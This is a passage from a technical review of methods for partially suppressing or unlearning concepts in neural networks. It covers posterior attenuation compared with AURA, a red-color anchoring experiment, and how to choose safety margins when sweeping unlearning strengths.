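Here f_c(x) is how common the value x is for concept c, and the sum runs over all the concepts. Suppose someone wants to suppress sports in a model that reads four kinds of news. If a neuron's value is 50, and the frequencies of that value are 0.06 for sports and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 for the others, then π is 0.6 and the method reduces the value to 20. If 50 were equally common for all four kinds of news, the method would reduce the value only to 37.5.

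The method does not change values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's average, because too few examples fall there for a reliable estimate. This creates another jump. If the average for sports is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, a value of 124 could drop nearly to zero while a value of 126 stays the same.

The table shows the results for news categories in Gemma 2 2B. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target category minus the average drop on the others. AURA, an earlier method, multiplies each relevant neuron by a fixed factor, so it is the closest comparison to a constant dose.

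| Method | Ordinary neurons: selectivity | Ordinary neurons: rise in perplexity | Autoencoder features: selectivity | Autoencoder features: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior attenuation | 35 points | 0.39 | 60 points | 0.23 |
| AURA | 11 points | 2.13 | 58 points | 0.59 |
| Setting neurons to zero | 10 points | 16.91 | 60 points | 4.76 |

Posterior attenuation raised perplexity the least in all 25 main comparisons, across five datasets. AURA was more often the most selective method by accuracy, so the main benefit of posterior attenuation is that it damages the model's writing less. Posterior attenuation worked better on sparse-autoencoder features because their values overlap less between concepts.

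However, it has no overall strength setting. It partially suppresses individual neurons to remove the concept as fully as possible. A developer who wanted only to weaken the concept could multiply by 1 − λπ(x) and vary λ, but Fereidouni and colleagues didn't test this, and the resulting curve could still have a threshold.

### Training a concept onto a known axis

A concept would be easier to suppress selectively if it were represented in a known place in the model. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to represent the color red this way. Each network compresses a color into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. During training, the researchers pulled examples labeled "red" toward the first axis. They needed only about 83 labels among 96,064 training examples.

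The network also scales every activation to length one, so the component along the red axis cannot exceed 1. This gives the dose a natural scale before any sweep. When the researchers removed the component completely, the reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they would expect if red became middle gray. Lime and purple were unaffected, and the error for other colors grew with the square of their similarity to red.

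Permanent removal was harder because deleting the weights for the red axis damaged cyan as much as red. Training had not stopped the network from using that axis for cyan too. The researchers solved this by pushing all colors away from the axis early in training and then pulling red back toward it. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

These results come from the most selective of the models with the best overall tradeoffs in 60 training runs, and the selectivity of deletion varied considerably between runs. Fraser and Wielopolski also removed red completely in these tests, so they didn't measure a dose–response curve. A developer who knows the axis knows where to intervene, but later layers could still turn a gradual change along it into a sudden change in the output. The method also has to be part of training, and it hasn't been tested on language models.

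### Safety margins in partial unlearning

Partial unlearning requires a separate sweep of t for each concept, because concepts disappear at different points between the original and unlearned weights. If three painting styles disappear at t = 0.55, 0.7 and 0.8, a setting of 0.75 would remove the first two but not the third.

A sweep takes fairly little compute with weight interpolation, since the developer trains one unlearned model per concept and then only has to test mixtures. Testing ten values of the RMU coefficient for each of 12 concepts would take 120 training runs.

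The final setting should also be somewhat past the measured threshold. If a developer tests 16 evenly spaced mixtures, and a style is present at 0.60 and gone at 0.67, the threshold could be anywhere in between. The sweep should include indirect prompts, and the margin should allow for untested prompts. Even with a large margin, the model may still have the underlying knowledge.

This margin can also remove abilities the model should keep, because related concepts have thresholds too. Suppose that, on the path to a model without Van Gogh's style, his style disappears at t = 0.60 and Monet's at 0.68. A setting of 0.62 removes only Van Gogh's style, but adding a margin of 0.1 to his threshold gives 0.70, which removes both. If no other concept has a threshold nearby, the same margin may do very little damage. The sweep should therefore measure both the target and related concepts at every setting.

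Margins are especially hard to accommodate when a developer merges several unlearned models. If two concepts have thresholds of 0.40 and 0.55, a weighted average can just remove both, because the thresholds add up to 0.95. Adding a margin of 0.05 to each raises the total to 1.05, which is too much because the weights must add up to 1.

Adding the weight changes instead of averaging them avoids this limit, but the margin still moves the model further from its original weights. Raising every dose from 0.6 to 0.7 increases that distance by about 17%.
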